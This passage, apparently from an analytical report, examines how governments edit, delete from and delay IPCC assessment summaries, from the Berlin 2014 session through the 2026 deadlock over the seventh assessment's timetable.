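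A contact group spent three days discussing the use of income to group countries. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPCC Working Group III* (2014), the authors answered that researchers use income widely and that it was the best single predictor of emissions of the indicators they had assessed. Four groups kept similar countries together better than any other number. Grouping countries by region, or only as developed and developing, would have hidden the poorest countries, whose emissions remain low. Opponents replied that income ignores rich countries' past emissions and that the World Bank had not designed its categories for climate policy. Some suggested that "science has been manipulated for political purposes".

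Some governments offered a footnote explaining that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others called this insufficient. On the last day, the authors offered to drop the word "income" from the section, except in one footnote on method, and to keep four very similar groups. Several governments refused that too. Neither offer dealt with countries changing groups. Printing the 2005 and 2010 versions side by side would have done so, but the Bulletin does not mention anyone proposing it.

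### What the delegates deleted

On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, told the plenary that the contact group had failed. Delegates accepted his proposal to delete four figures:

- carbon dioxide emissions by region
- greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- trends in greenhouse gas emissions by income group
- carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by income group, counted both where countries burn the fuel and where people consume the resulting goods

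The regional figure went with the others, although regions were what China had asked for.

The contact group then tried to save the accompanying text. Many participants objected even to "developed countries" and "developing countries", and the authors thought phrases like "some other countries" were uninformative. The authors proposed deleting part of one paragraph and all of two others, and the group agreed. One government wanted at least to refer readers to the chapters behind the deleted text. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and two references were also deleted. One was to the first chapter of the underlying report, Victor, Zhou and colleagues' *Introductory Chapter* (2014). A Chinese scientist had co-led that chapter, and its lead authors included an Egyptian, an Indian and a Saudi.

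The objecting governments also lost material that supported their own case. One deleted graph showed median emissions of 13 tonnes per person in high-income countries and 1.4 tonnes in low-income ones. The figure that counted emissions by consumption would probably have helped China, because it makes many goods for richer countries. Many delegates regretted losing that figure.

Germany also asked to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which stated that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. Delegates postponed the request until the dispute over groups had ended, and then could not agree on it.

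Twelve governments still objected to the underlying report after the deletions. Saudi Arabia declared that it would not consider itself bound by the income groups in the chapters, and ten others supported it, including two small island states, the Maldives and the Bahamas. Bolivia registered its own reservation, saying the groups might be appropriate for science but not for policymaking.

Edenhofer wrote about the session in *Science* that July. He rejected the charge that the document had become a summary by policymakers, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), an announcement from PIK, the Potsdam institute where he worked. He thought the hard problem was that facts and values are entangled in this kind of research, and that changing the panel's procedures would not separate them. In the same issue, David Victor, who had co-led the first chapter,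 and two colleagues examined the dispute in *Getting serious about categorizing countries*.

The outcome was different when authors could answer an objection with a number. The draft stated that fossil fuels had produced 80% of emissions growth between 2000 and 2010. Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Egypt and others, wanted to start from 1970 instead, saying this would make the fossil fuel share smaller. Pachauri, the panel's chairman, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction" of the panel's responsibility. The authors and delegates agreed on a sentence covering both periods. The share was about 78% from 1970 to 2010 and similar from 2000 to 2010, so the longer period made almost no difference.

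### Two hours on international cooperation

Delegates at the same session cut even more from the section on international agreements, and this time no particular bloc was responsible. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had led the drafting with a Chinese colleague. In a letter to the co-chairs, published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014), he wrote that delegates reached the section at about 10 p.m. on the Friday and refused to discuss it in plenary. The co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable text. The group removed almost 75% of the draft, including nearly all the explanations and examples beneath the headings.

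Stavins blamed rich and poor countries alike. Several delegates in the group, perhaps most, were climate negotiators, and he was asking them to approve a critical assessment of agreements they had helped negotiate. An objection from one or two countries was sometimes enough to remove an example. He thought the delegates were doing their jobs and that the panel should not have put them in this position.

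The co-chairs' reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), pointed out that authors had agreed to the approved text and that the chapters and technical summary were unaffected. The second point matters more, because an author's consent is weak evidence of a text's quality if the alternative is to have no summary. Stavins told a reporter for the Rainforest Journalism Fund that he gave in because refusing would have "brought down the house of cards".

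Deletion works well as a tactic because the objecting government only has to hold out until everyone else prefers a shorter summary to an unfinished one. Chris Field, who co-chaired Working Group II, told the Associated Press for *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. That describes Berlin well, but governments can also get material added if the authors have already assessed it, which gives them something to trade.

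### The comments leaked in 2021

In October 2021, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, Unearthed, obtained more than 30,000 comments from governments, companies, academics and others on a draft of the Working Group III report for the sixth assessment (Euronews, 2021).

Brazil and Argentina, which export beef and animal feed, wanted the authors to remove statements that eating less meat and more plants would help the climate. DW's *Leaks show attempts to water down UN climate report* also lists Saudi Arabia, Iran, Australia, Japan and OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, as arguing for carbon capture. An adviser to the Saudi oil ministry asked the authors to cut phrases such as "the need for urgent and accelerated mitigation actions at all scales", according to IFLScience's *Leaked documents show countries lobbying against climate action ahead of COP26*. Some wealthy countries questioned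 whether they needed to help poorer ones pay for green technology, Global Citizen reported, citing the BBC.

The most disputed comment came from Australia. Greenpeace's *Fossil fuel producing countries pushing back against climate action* describes an Australian official rejecting the conclusion that phasing out coal plants is one of the most important ways to cut emissions. The Australian government called the claims of interference "categorically false", according to SBS's *Australia rejects leaked claims it lobbied to change major UN climate report*. Both could be right in a sense, since governments normally comment during the review. Whether a hostile comment amounts to interference depends on the reasons given for it and how the authors respond.

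The comments don't show which of the changes governments wanted were made. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites journalist Michael Thomas, who compared a draft leaked in 2021 with the summary that governments approved in March 2023. He found that the approved summary omitted a sentence saying that plant-based diets produce up to 50% lower emissions than a typical Western diet, and he held Brazil and Argentina responsible. The approved summary also omitted a mention of "vested interests" as an obstacle to change.

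Such a comparison cannot show who removed the text. The authors revised their drafts several times in those two years and may have cut it themselves, either under pressure or to save space. The draft that went to the 2023 session already used the milder phrase "healthy diets". Finland and Norway wanted the phrase to refer to the environment as well.

### Interlaken, 2023: a caveat for a caveat

Delegates in Interlaken argued mainly about which findings to include and how prominently to present them, because a synthesis report draws only on earlier reports from the same cycle. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) reports that no single delegation dominated.

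The argument over carbon dioxide removal, or taking the gas out of the air, comes closest to open trading. Germany wanted a paragraph on net-zero emissions to describe how feasible the various removal methods were and how little they had been deployed. The Saudi delegate answered that if the paragraph mentioned barriers to carbon removal, her country would require similar language elsewhere on the feasibility of solar and other renewables. She repeated the threat later. The authors kept the barriers out of that paragraph because, they said, a later one covered them. They may have been right about the repetition, but the Saudi threat was unrelated to whether the barriers existed.

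Bargaining made another paragraph more informative. Germany and Norway asked for more on the limits of carbon capture and storage, and the authors offered one sentence from an earlier summary. Saudi Arabia said that any addition should include the benefits and asked for the whole paragraph containing that sentence. France thought this could be a compromise, and the authors agreed. Climate Home News' *Governments battle over carbon removal and renewables in IPCC report* reports that the resulting footnote lists technological, economic and social barriers but also describes the technology as mature for gas processing and oil recovery.

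Saudi Arabia and China also defended the sentence "CDR [carbon dioxide removal] will be necessary to achieve net-negative CO2 emissions". France, Germany and Denmark were worried about promoting an unproven technology. The sentence stayed. It is true almost by definition, because emissions are net negative only when people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

### Solar power and the "root cause"

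Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, asked to add a sentence saying that in much of the world, electricity from the sun and wind already cost less than fossil energy. Germany called this addition "paramount". Finland said fossil fuel use is the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia then "strongly opposed inclusion of the sentence".

Several news outlets, including Bloomberg in a story that Stars and Stripes carried, took the opposed sentence to be one that named fossil fuels as the root cause. The Bulletin's account does not mention such a draft sentence. It reads more naturally as describing a dispute about the price of solar and wind, with Finland commenting in support.

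The authors instead proposed saying that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than changing to low-emission ones. India thought even this favoured developed countries, because it left out feasibility and other challenges, but delegates approved it. The sentence it replaced was a proposal from the floor, so Saudi Arabia had prevented an addition rather than secured a deletion, although some journalists described the change as replacing a clear sentence with a vague one. The European governments did better in a later paragraph, where the authors added that solar and wind can make a large contribution to cutting emissions.

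### Numbers and money

China's best-known success in Interlaken was also smaller than it sounded, because it made emission figures less prominent in the text without removing them from the report. The draft listed the emission cuts consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, including a 60% cut in greenhouse gases by 2035. Tanzania, with China, India and Saudi Arabia, wanted to move the numbers to a footnote, and China later asked to delete the 2035 projections. Belgium, Finland and the United States had suggested a table, and China eventually proposed one containing all the original numbers, which the authors accepted.

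Rich countries raised most of the objections to text on finance. Switzerland, with American support, wanted to delete a sentence about gaps in climate finance for developing countries, arguing that the term "climate finance" had no common definition. Saudi Arabia called the sentence a statement of fact. The United States also joined Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands in trying to remove a figure on investment needs from the longer report. China and Mexico defended the figure. It stayed, and the United States had its opposition recorded.

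India, Saudi Arabia and Brazil wanted the summary to mention rich countries' promise of $100 billion a year by 2020. Delegates approved a sentence noting that finance flows to developing countries had fallen below the collective goal in 2018.

The table gives some of what seven governments sought in Interlaken.

| Government | Sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep out text making the pace of emission cuts depend on technology transfer | The authors said other paragraphs covered the subject |
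| China | Delete the projections for 2035 | They moved to a table |
| Norway | Call remaining emissions "hard-to-abate"; estimate how much carbon removal net zero needs | The authors accepted the label but had no figures for an estimate |
| Germany | Emphasise wind and solar; explain the limits of carbon capture | New text on wind and solar; a footnote with limits and benefits |
| Finland | State that solar and wind had become cheaper and widely available | A vaguer sentence on the cost of high-emission systems |
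| India | Delete a comparison of carbon dioxide levels with the past two million years; include emissions from before 1990 | The comparison stayed; the earlier emissions went in |
| Saudi Arabia | Add "without additional abatement" to a warning about fossil fuel infrastructure | Accepted |

Bloomberg also reported that Norway had forced a change in one paragraph from "deep, rapid, and sustained" emission reductions to "strong" ones. The Bulletin records the change but does not attribute it to any country. An official at the Norwegian Environment Agency told Bloomberg that Norway supported stressing the urgency but agreed that other parts of the document stressed it enough.

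### Who counts as vulnerable?

Governments also compete to have their own regions described as particularly vulnerable to climate change. Changemakr Asia's *Nations fight to be called climate vulnerable in IPCC report* explains that this recognition can help a country obtain climate finance. One sentence in the Interlaken draft listed Africa, the least developed countries and small island states as places that would suffer disproportionate losses if the world delayed cutting emissions. Mexico and Chile wanted to add Latin America, and India asked why Asia was missing.

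The IPCC authors first proposed replacing the list of climate-vulnerable regions with "developing and least developed countries". Norway objected, supported by the United States, Germany, Egypt and others, because many of the small island delegates had already gone home and could not defend their place on the list. The next version added Asia and Central and South America, and the United States then had the Arctic added. Mexico pushed for "Latin America", which the authors said the literature did not support, and settled for a footnote explaining that southern Mexico belongs to one of the listed climate regions. Islands Business' *Nations fight to be called climate vulnerable in IPCC report* says that Africa and the small islands were nearly cut from one passage.

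Science is of limited help in settling such disputes because researchers have no agreed method for measuring vulnerability. A draft summary from Working Group II in 2022 included a world map of vulnerability. Climate Home News' *Mapping vulnerability* reports that the map was left out of the approved version, although the full report has a similar one.

### When is strengthening also distortion?

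Small island and European states asked for stronger text throughout the Interlaken session and often got some of it. Saint Lucia had "losses and damages" added to a sentence on rising risks. Saint Kitts and Nevis wanted the summary to say that some limits to adaptation had been "reached" rather than "emerging", and the authors changed the sentence to acknowledge present losses. Switzerland had "strong" emission reductions changed to "deep, rapid, and sustained" in one headline, and Germany and Tanzania got similar wording elsewhere.

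Requests to strengthen the text do not necessarily distort it. A draft can be too cautious, and a delegate from an island that is losing its coast may notice this sooner than an author would. Such requests are a concern when they go beyond the evidence. The authors refused several requests for more severe descriptions of the dangers of temporarily exceeding 1.5°C, and they rejected a figure for "large-scale" carbon removal because it would not have reflected the earlier report accurately.

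Selective emphasis is harder to police. Germany wanted to change a sentence saying that new technologies have trade-offs "requiring" effective governance, because it conveyed a negative message. The authors refused. Germany also complained that a sentence on the drawbacks of restoring ecosystems was "too negative". Luxembourg wanted to present the economic disruption from rapid emission cuts as something people "actually wanted". Both governments favour strong climate policy and were trying to make its drawbacks less visible, much as Saudi Arabia does for fossil fuels. Even an accurate addition can serve an interest, as the sentence on ten countries that Germany wanted to add in Berlin would have drawn attention to large developing emitters just before a negotiation over who should cut emissions.

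Some authors think that governments have strengthened the text too much. The economist Richard Tol took his name off the Working Group II summary in 2014 because he considered it "alarmist", Countercurrents reported, though his withdrawal does not establish that the text was wrong.

Since governments find it harder to add a claim than to cut one, the procedure probably restrains exaggeration better than it restrains omission.

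## How much do governments change, and does their approval do more good than harm?

The disputes in Madrid, Brussels and Berlin are well documented partly because so much went wrong there, so they are a poor guide to how governments usually change a summary. Mach and colleagues included calmer sessions too. They compared the texts of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, as approved in 2007, 2013 and 2014, with the drafts sent out for the last round of government comments.

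All eight summaries grew, by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from about 8,300 words to 10,500, excluding figures and tables. Deletions were fairly rare. In six of the eight summaries, the revisions removed at most 17 words for every 100 they added. The figure was 47 for Working Group II's 2007 summary, approved in Brussels, and 33 for Working Group III's 2014 summary, approved in Berlin.

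Mach and colleagues also measured nine passages from the fifth assessment that they considered politically sensitive:

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Working Group I | 132 | 217 |
| The "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in warming | Working Group I | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions and climate targets | Working Group I | 145 | 275 |
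| Global economic impacts | Working Group II | 113 | 259 |
| Fundamental change ("transformation") in response to warming | Working Group II | 163 | 153 |
| Box on dangerous climate change | Working Group II | 445 | 593 |
| Approaches to cutting emissions, including ethics | Working Group III | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation | Working Group III | 677 | 233 |
| Box on dangerous climate change | Synthesis report | 156 | 0 |

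Governments usually dealt with a sensitive finding by adding explanations and qualifications to it. The section on international cooperation, which Stavins had helped draft, lost two thirds of its words. (His own figure of almost 75% is relative to the later draft that authors brought to Berlin.) The two boxes covered the same subject, but governments approved one in March 2014 and deleted the other that autumn. Mach and colleagues attributed the different outcomes partly to how well the chairs ran each session. One of those colleagues, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group whose box survived.

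Word counts are a poor measure of what a summary has lost, since deleting one figure or box may matter more than many small rewordings. The Berlin summary grew by 27% even though delegates had removed its figures on emissions by region and income, and the 2014 synthesis report grew by 35% despite losing its box.

### What the revisions were for

Mach and colleagues followed the 2014 Working Group II summary more closely. They had a third version, which the summary's authors had revised after reading governments' written comments and then brought to the approval session. They listed 886 revisions, splitting a sentence where its parts had changed for different reasons. Of these, 598 were already in the third version, and the authors and delegates made the other 288 during the session.

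About two thirds of the changes came before the plenary, but authors were responding to government comments then too, so governments may have prompted many of those changes. Changes made at the plenary were larger on average, making up a third of the revisions but 46% of the extra words.

Katharine Mach then assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven, and a colleague checked her coding. Clarity and scientific rigour made up 38% of the purposes before the session and 23% during it. Policy relevance rose from 6% to 15%, and comprehensiveness, which often meant adding examples, rose from 8% to 15%. This fits the defenders' view that delegates mostly ask authors to explain themselves and to cover what a ministry needs to know.

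But the list has no category for changes that protect a government's negotiating position. A delegate who wants to make a finding vaguer will ask for balance or further explanation, and a coder could reasonably classify the resulting change as either. One category covers how heavily a claim is qualified and accounts for about 6% of the purposes in the session, but the published totals do not separate claims that became stronger from those that became weaker.

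Three of the paper's four authors had edited the report whose summary they coded. They had a better idea than an outsider of why each change happened, but they were also judging revisions to their own work. They chose this summary because they knew it best. It had lost little text, and coding the Berlin summary would have been a harder test.

Gabriel Chan, who had worked on the Working Group III report, thought the study matched his experience of the process, but said in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* (2016) that it did not examine how well the summaries represent the full reports. This is a more basic problem, because comparing two drafts of a summary cannot show whether governments distort an assessment. That requires comparing what the chapters emphasise with what the summary leaves out.

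The evidence on readability is more favorable to approval. An earlier analysis by Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues found the summaries harder to read than Einstein's physics papers, and often harder after approval than before. It relied on a formula that uses only word and sentence length. When Mach and colleagues applied the same formula more consistently, leaving out figure captions and references to chapters, four of the eight summaries became easier to read after approval. They put little trust in this result because the formula treats "ppm" as an easy word. They also used software that measures, among other things, how clearly a text connects its ideas, and most of the summaries improved on that measure. On several measures the summaries were as readable as professionally edited World Bank reports, although their vocabulary was more abstract. Approval does not seem to make the prose much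 worse, but these measures don't show whether it weakens the content.

### Who speaks, and how much

According to Hughes, the European Union and its members made 24% of the interventions that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded at the three working-group approval sessions of 2021 and 2022, while India made 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

Larger delegations did not necessarily speak more. Japan has sent an average of 15 people to the approvals of synthesis reports and India fewer than three, yet India spoke far more often. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions, twice China's share.

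These percentages do not measure influence. They count a delegate who supports the authors the same as one who wants to delete their paragraph, and the Caribbean delegates often spoke in the authors' support. They also don't show which requests succeeded, and they miss most of what happens in contact groups and huddles, where the Bulletin does not name countries. China's 3% could understate its influence, because a government that only needs to withhold its agreement to a few sentences does not need to speak often.

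The Working Group III summary of 2022 grew from 31 pages to 53 during its approval, making it the longest the panel had produced. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted this, because a long summary is harder for journalists and ministers to use. Mach and colleagues interpret growth in the earlier summaries more favourably, as a sign that authors were adding examples and explanations. Both interpretations are probably right about some of the additions. The 2022 text gained useful detail, but it also gained "unabated" in front of several references to fossil fuels, and a page count can't distinguish between these kinds of change.

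### Do authors soften drafts in advance?

A comparison of drafts also misses anything that authors left out before governments saw the text. De Pryck describes how authors and bureau members check a draft before the session to make sure that they can defend each statement and that none crosses a government's red line. They sometimes keep a risky passage and fight for it, but this check can also lead them to censor themselves. A likely example is the feasibility figure that Working Group III withdrew before its 2022 session, after hostile government comments.

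Some researchers think the caution begins with scientists themselves. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), proposed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations and found that underestimates were more common than overestimates. The panel's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures stayed within the projected range, towards its upper end. The 1990 report, however, had predicted more warming than followed.

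Their most detailed case is the Antarctic ice sheet in the 2007 assessment. New observations showed parts of the ice moving towards the sea much faster than models had predicted. The scientists writing the assessment did not trust the models and had little published work to replace them, so they left any further acceleration out of their numbers and added a caveat. They projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

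Brysse and colleagues attribute the caution mainly to scientific norms of restraint and objectivity, reinforced by fear of public attack, and give governments a small part. In 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". No plenary of governments had to approve NASA's press releases, so scientists can evidently become cautious without that pressure.

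There may still be an indirect link to obstruction. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, told Brysse and colleagues that the attacks on Ben Santer after the Madrid session had made later authors much more careful. If he is right, the campaign against chapter 8 affected later reports even though it failed to change the chapter itself.

The climate blog RealClimate (2019) questioned the "least drama" thesis, arguing that the ice sheet and ozone cases show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. This fits the Antarctic case well, since the assessment authors included only what they could calculate. If that is right, the bias should shrink as models improve, whatever governments do.

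Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, come closer to testing the governments' role. They counted 3,191 uses of confidence language in the 2013 report of Working Group I and ranked each term by how much certainty it expressed. On a scale from 1 for "very low confidence" to 5 for "very high confidence", the average in the approved summary was 3.3. The averages for the technical summary and the chapters, which governments do not edit, were almost the same. If delegates had systematically lowered the confidence ratings, the approved summary should have scored lower than the rest.

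This is only partly reassuring. The average excludes deleted findings and findings that the authors stated as plain fact. Authors presumably choose some of their firmest conclusions for a summary, which should raise its score above that of the chapters, so equal scores could mean that some findings were weakened. The test also covers only the physical science, where delegates have the least room to argue.

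Herrando-Pérez and colleagues consider the whole report too cautious. They blame the panel's guidance to authors, the complexity of the climate and pressure from people who reject climate science. But the panel has also overstated things. In 2007 it said the Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to melt completely by 2035, which was wrong by centuries. The evidence that authors are too cautious is fairly good, but the evidence that governments cause this caution consists mostly of interviews and a few known cases.

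### Is approval worth its cost?

Field is the procedure's most enthusiastic defender. He told Inside Climate News that it was "a little jewel", because it is the only place where scientists can try out their explanations on governments. In 2015, he and his fellow co-chair, Vicente Barros, had argued that approval creates shared ownership of the science, and that this ownership gives the reports much of their influence. Both men had an obvious stake in the process. De Pryck, who had no such stake, mentions that campaign groups have started to use approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. A government would look foolish telling a court that a sentence it had approved was wrong.

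Edenhofer made a more guarded defence after Berlin. In their reply to Stavins for the IPCC, he and his co-chairs called the summary scientifically credible and described it as the "current consensus between governments", while admitting that scientists would have liked a broader one. According to PIK, he also compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who choose the route, although in Berlin governments had removed some of the scientists' material from the summary. He warned that the panel would become less relevant to policy if it could not find a way to assess climate policies in documents that governments approve.

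Stavins complained that the process had "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity", at least in his section, though he did not dispute that approval gives a summary political weight. In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up for the Resources website, he added that governments had deleted passages that conflicted with their negotiating positions, without questioning their scientific validity. He suggested that the panel publicise its technical summary and chapter summaries instead of the approved summary.

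*At the IPCC* (Broome, 2014) describes a section on ethics that survived the same session, though with less in it. Broome and his fellow authors spent three and a half days negotiating this one page with several dozen delegations, some of which sent photographs of the screen to their capitals and took instructions by phone. One delegate warned them privately that his side was close to deleting the whole section. They replied that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could publish whatever they liked in the press.

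Broome concluded that the summary contained nothing its authors had not approved, but did not give the complete picture as they saw it. Their power to refuse an edit can achieve little more than this, since it lets them keep out false statements but not force governments to accept true ones. After Berlin, it is hard to agree with John Houghton's earlier claim that no wording in the summaries had changed for political reasons.

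Defenders and critics agree that the underlying report and the technical summary remain intact, which limits the damage. How much this helps depends on who reads them. Broome says that the technical summary is not especially technical, but that its name puts people off.

De Pryck is concerned that approval does a less visible harm, because governments tend to accept general statements about the whole world more easily than statements that implicate particular countries or industries. A summary they have all approved may therefore contain little that a minister can use, although the point of involving governments was to make it useful. Some researchers have proposed moving the most contentious political questions from the panel to separate assessments that governments do not control.

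In practice, the two sides' views were fairly similar. Edenhofer and Stavins both co-wrote Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016), which stresses the panel's importance as a public link between scholars and policymakers. Inside Climate News reported that Chan and Stavins also recommended giving authors and officials more time together before an approval session.

For the physical science of climate, approval probably does more good than harm. It mostly added explanation to sensitive findings, the average confidence rating matched that in the chapters, and authors could refuse changes that the evidence didn't support. Approval looks more harmful when an assessment evaluates what governments have done or promised, because delegates are judging their own governments' work and can remove the most important content with a short deletion.

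The case for government approval depends on a benefit that researchers have mostly inferred, which is that approval makes governments more willing to accept or act on a finding. Mach and colleagues measured how much the summaries grew and when the revisions occurred, but not this effect. A proper test would compare two summaries of the same evidence, only one of them approved by governments. The Montreal Protocol's panels offer a rough comparison, because governments have acted on their conclusions for decades without editing the text. This suggests that approval is not always necessary, although replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer was much easier than replacing fossil fuels.

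## What happens when governments stall an assessment instead of editing it?

Governments can keep an assessment from having much influence without changing its text. They can delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform, or withhold its funding. They can refuse to approve its summary, or approve the summary and later decline to acknowledge the report. Since 2024, the IPCC has faced both delays and funding problems in a dispute over when to publish its seventh assessment.

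### Six sessions without a timetable

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. Six months later, according to Keating's (2026) *Q&A* for the news site Carbon Brief, governments meeting in Istanbul agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029 but did not agree on dates for the three working group reports that have to come before it. They failed again in Sofia in the summer of 2024, in Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and in Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026.

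Governments settled the schedules of the previous two cycles "with little difficulty", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin reporters cited in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

The argument is about the second "global stocktake", which ends at the UN climate talks in November 2028. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years, and each review is supposed to guide the next round of national climate pledges. The first ended in 2023. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports finished in time for the second. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that have resisted this timeline.

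At the Lima session, attempts to settle the schedule led to further objections and delays. The co-chairs proposed approval sessions in May, June and July 2028. When governments complained that this was too compressed, the co-chairs moved the second session to July and the third to September, and gave reviewers more time. Ghana, Kenya, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia asked to put off discussing the new version until the next day. Some members of the contact group then requested a chart of the schedule. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, drew one up, and governments objected to the overlaps it showed between the review periods for different reports. Grenada called the revised schedule a "compromise of a compromise". Antigua and Barbuda complained that some interventions seemed aimed "more at delay than progress".

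Most governments in Lima supported the co-chairs, but a smaller and growing number opposed them. The panel's Principles formally allow governments to break such a deadlock by treating the publication dates as a procedural question and voting on them, but the panel kept looking for consensus. One likely reason is that governments outvoted on the dates would still have to approve the summaries, line by line, a few years later.

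The timetable was not on the provisional agenda in Bangkok, and many developing countries with tight budgets did not attend. The governments that did attend discussed how to reach agreement at the next session. They considered informal talks between sessions and a paper setting out the options, but Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports that no proposal won consensus.

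The authors have kept working because governments have let them continue one year at a time. Jim Skea, who now chairs the panel, called this the "worst option" in Lima. The authors are volunteers who do not know when their commitment will end, and scientists who want the reports to cite their research do not know when they must publish it.

### What ten months would change

Skea surveyed governments over the following months and brought a paper with three timetables to Addis Ababa in October 2026. He set up a contact group on the second day. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an account for Third World Network, describes the group working past its allotted time only on the second-to-last day, when it produced seven options and then cut them to four:

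| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Finished before the November 2028 talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 was the co-chairs' revised schedule from Lima. Option 3 came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called it "the ideal one".

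The report on physical science would come out in April or May 2028 under every option. Governments were arguing about the other two reports, on the impacts of climate change and on ways to cut emissions. Option 3 would publish the impacts report nine months later than option 1, and the emissions report ten months later. The delay is modest for a cycle of more than six years, but both reports would miss the November talks, and the next stocktake is not due until 2033. Under option 2, a five-month delay would be enough to exclude the emissions report from the review.

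Under all four options, the two disputed reports would appear too late for the stocktake's technical phase, in which participants go through the evidence. That phase ends in June 2028, and some governments had asked in Sofia for all three reports to come out before then. Antigua and Barbuda still wanted this in 2026 and proposed finishing between February and April 2028, but India pointed out that, according to the chair's own paper, publication before June was no longer feasible. Two years of disagreement had therefore ruled out the earlier schedule, though no one had decided to reject it.

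Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening. It had run over time, and many delegations from the least developed countries and small island states had to leave (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, Reuters). In Hangzhou the year before, talks overran by more than a day, and governments took the final decisions without the delegations that had gone home (Carbon Brief, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*). Suspending the session was fairer to the absent countries, but it also used up more time, which suited the governments that wanted later reports.

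Skea had said in April that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on a schedule by the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) therefore treated the Addis Ababa meeting as the last plenary at which they could do so. When the session resumed online in December, governments deferred the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea's deadline holds, the reports will miss the stocktake, and the supporters of a slower schedule have largely got what they wanted without having to persuade the panel to adopt their dates.

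It is less certain how much this will matter in 2028. One expert told Keating that missing the stocktake would be a "major historical break" and that opponents would use it to weaken the Paris Agreement. Lisa Schipper, a geographer who worked on the sixth assessment, called the refusal to set a deadline a clear tactic for playing down the panel's science, but noted that governments can still use research that has already been published. They will also have the new physical science report if it stays on schedule. For impacts and emissions, though, negotiators will have to rely on reports from 2022 or on individual studies, which a delegation can dismiss much more easily than a summary it has approved.

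### The case for waiting

Supporters of a slower timetable have serious arguments. The panel selected its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would give them less than three years. Governments would have to review several long drafts in overlapping periods while preparing for the UN climate negotiations. A large environment ministry can assign a team to each report, but a small one may need the same few officials to read them all. Kenya called a slower schedule a "great equaliser", because authors and ministries in developing countries have the most trouble keeping up with a fast one.

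India argues that more time would also let scientists in developing countries contribute more of the evidence. It said in Addis Ababa that its concerns were "not mechanical or logistical" and came from wanting these countries' scientific work to be properly represented. The worry is reasonable, because a few countries supply most of the authors who draft the summaries.

No IPCC rule ties the reports to the stocktake, which India described in Lima as "extraneous" to the panel's work. Governments have known about the mismatch in timing since 2017, when they considered three ways of dealing with it: shortening the assessment cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping cycles of about seven years and writing special reports for each stocktake. Bomzan notes that the task group they set up was deadlocked and could not recommend any of the three. Russia says that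 aligning the panel with the climate negotiations would send a "negative signal". This concern has some merit whatever Russia's interests are, because a scientific body that sets its calendar by a political event is somewhat easier to accuse of serving it.

Supporters of the co-chairs' schedule have answers to most of these objections. Antigua and Barbuda calculated that the schedule implied a cycle of about six and a half years, similar to the last two. Skea said he "struggled to see" why overlapping reviews were a problem, and the panel's rules already call for it to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. Vanuatu argued that fairness was a reason to avoid delay, because late reports would leave vulnerable countries without current science when they most need it.

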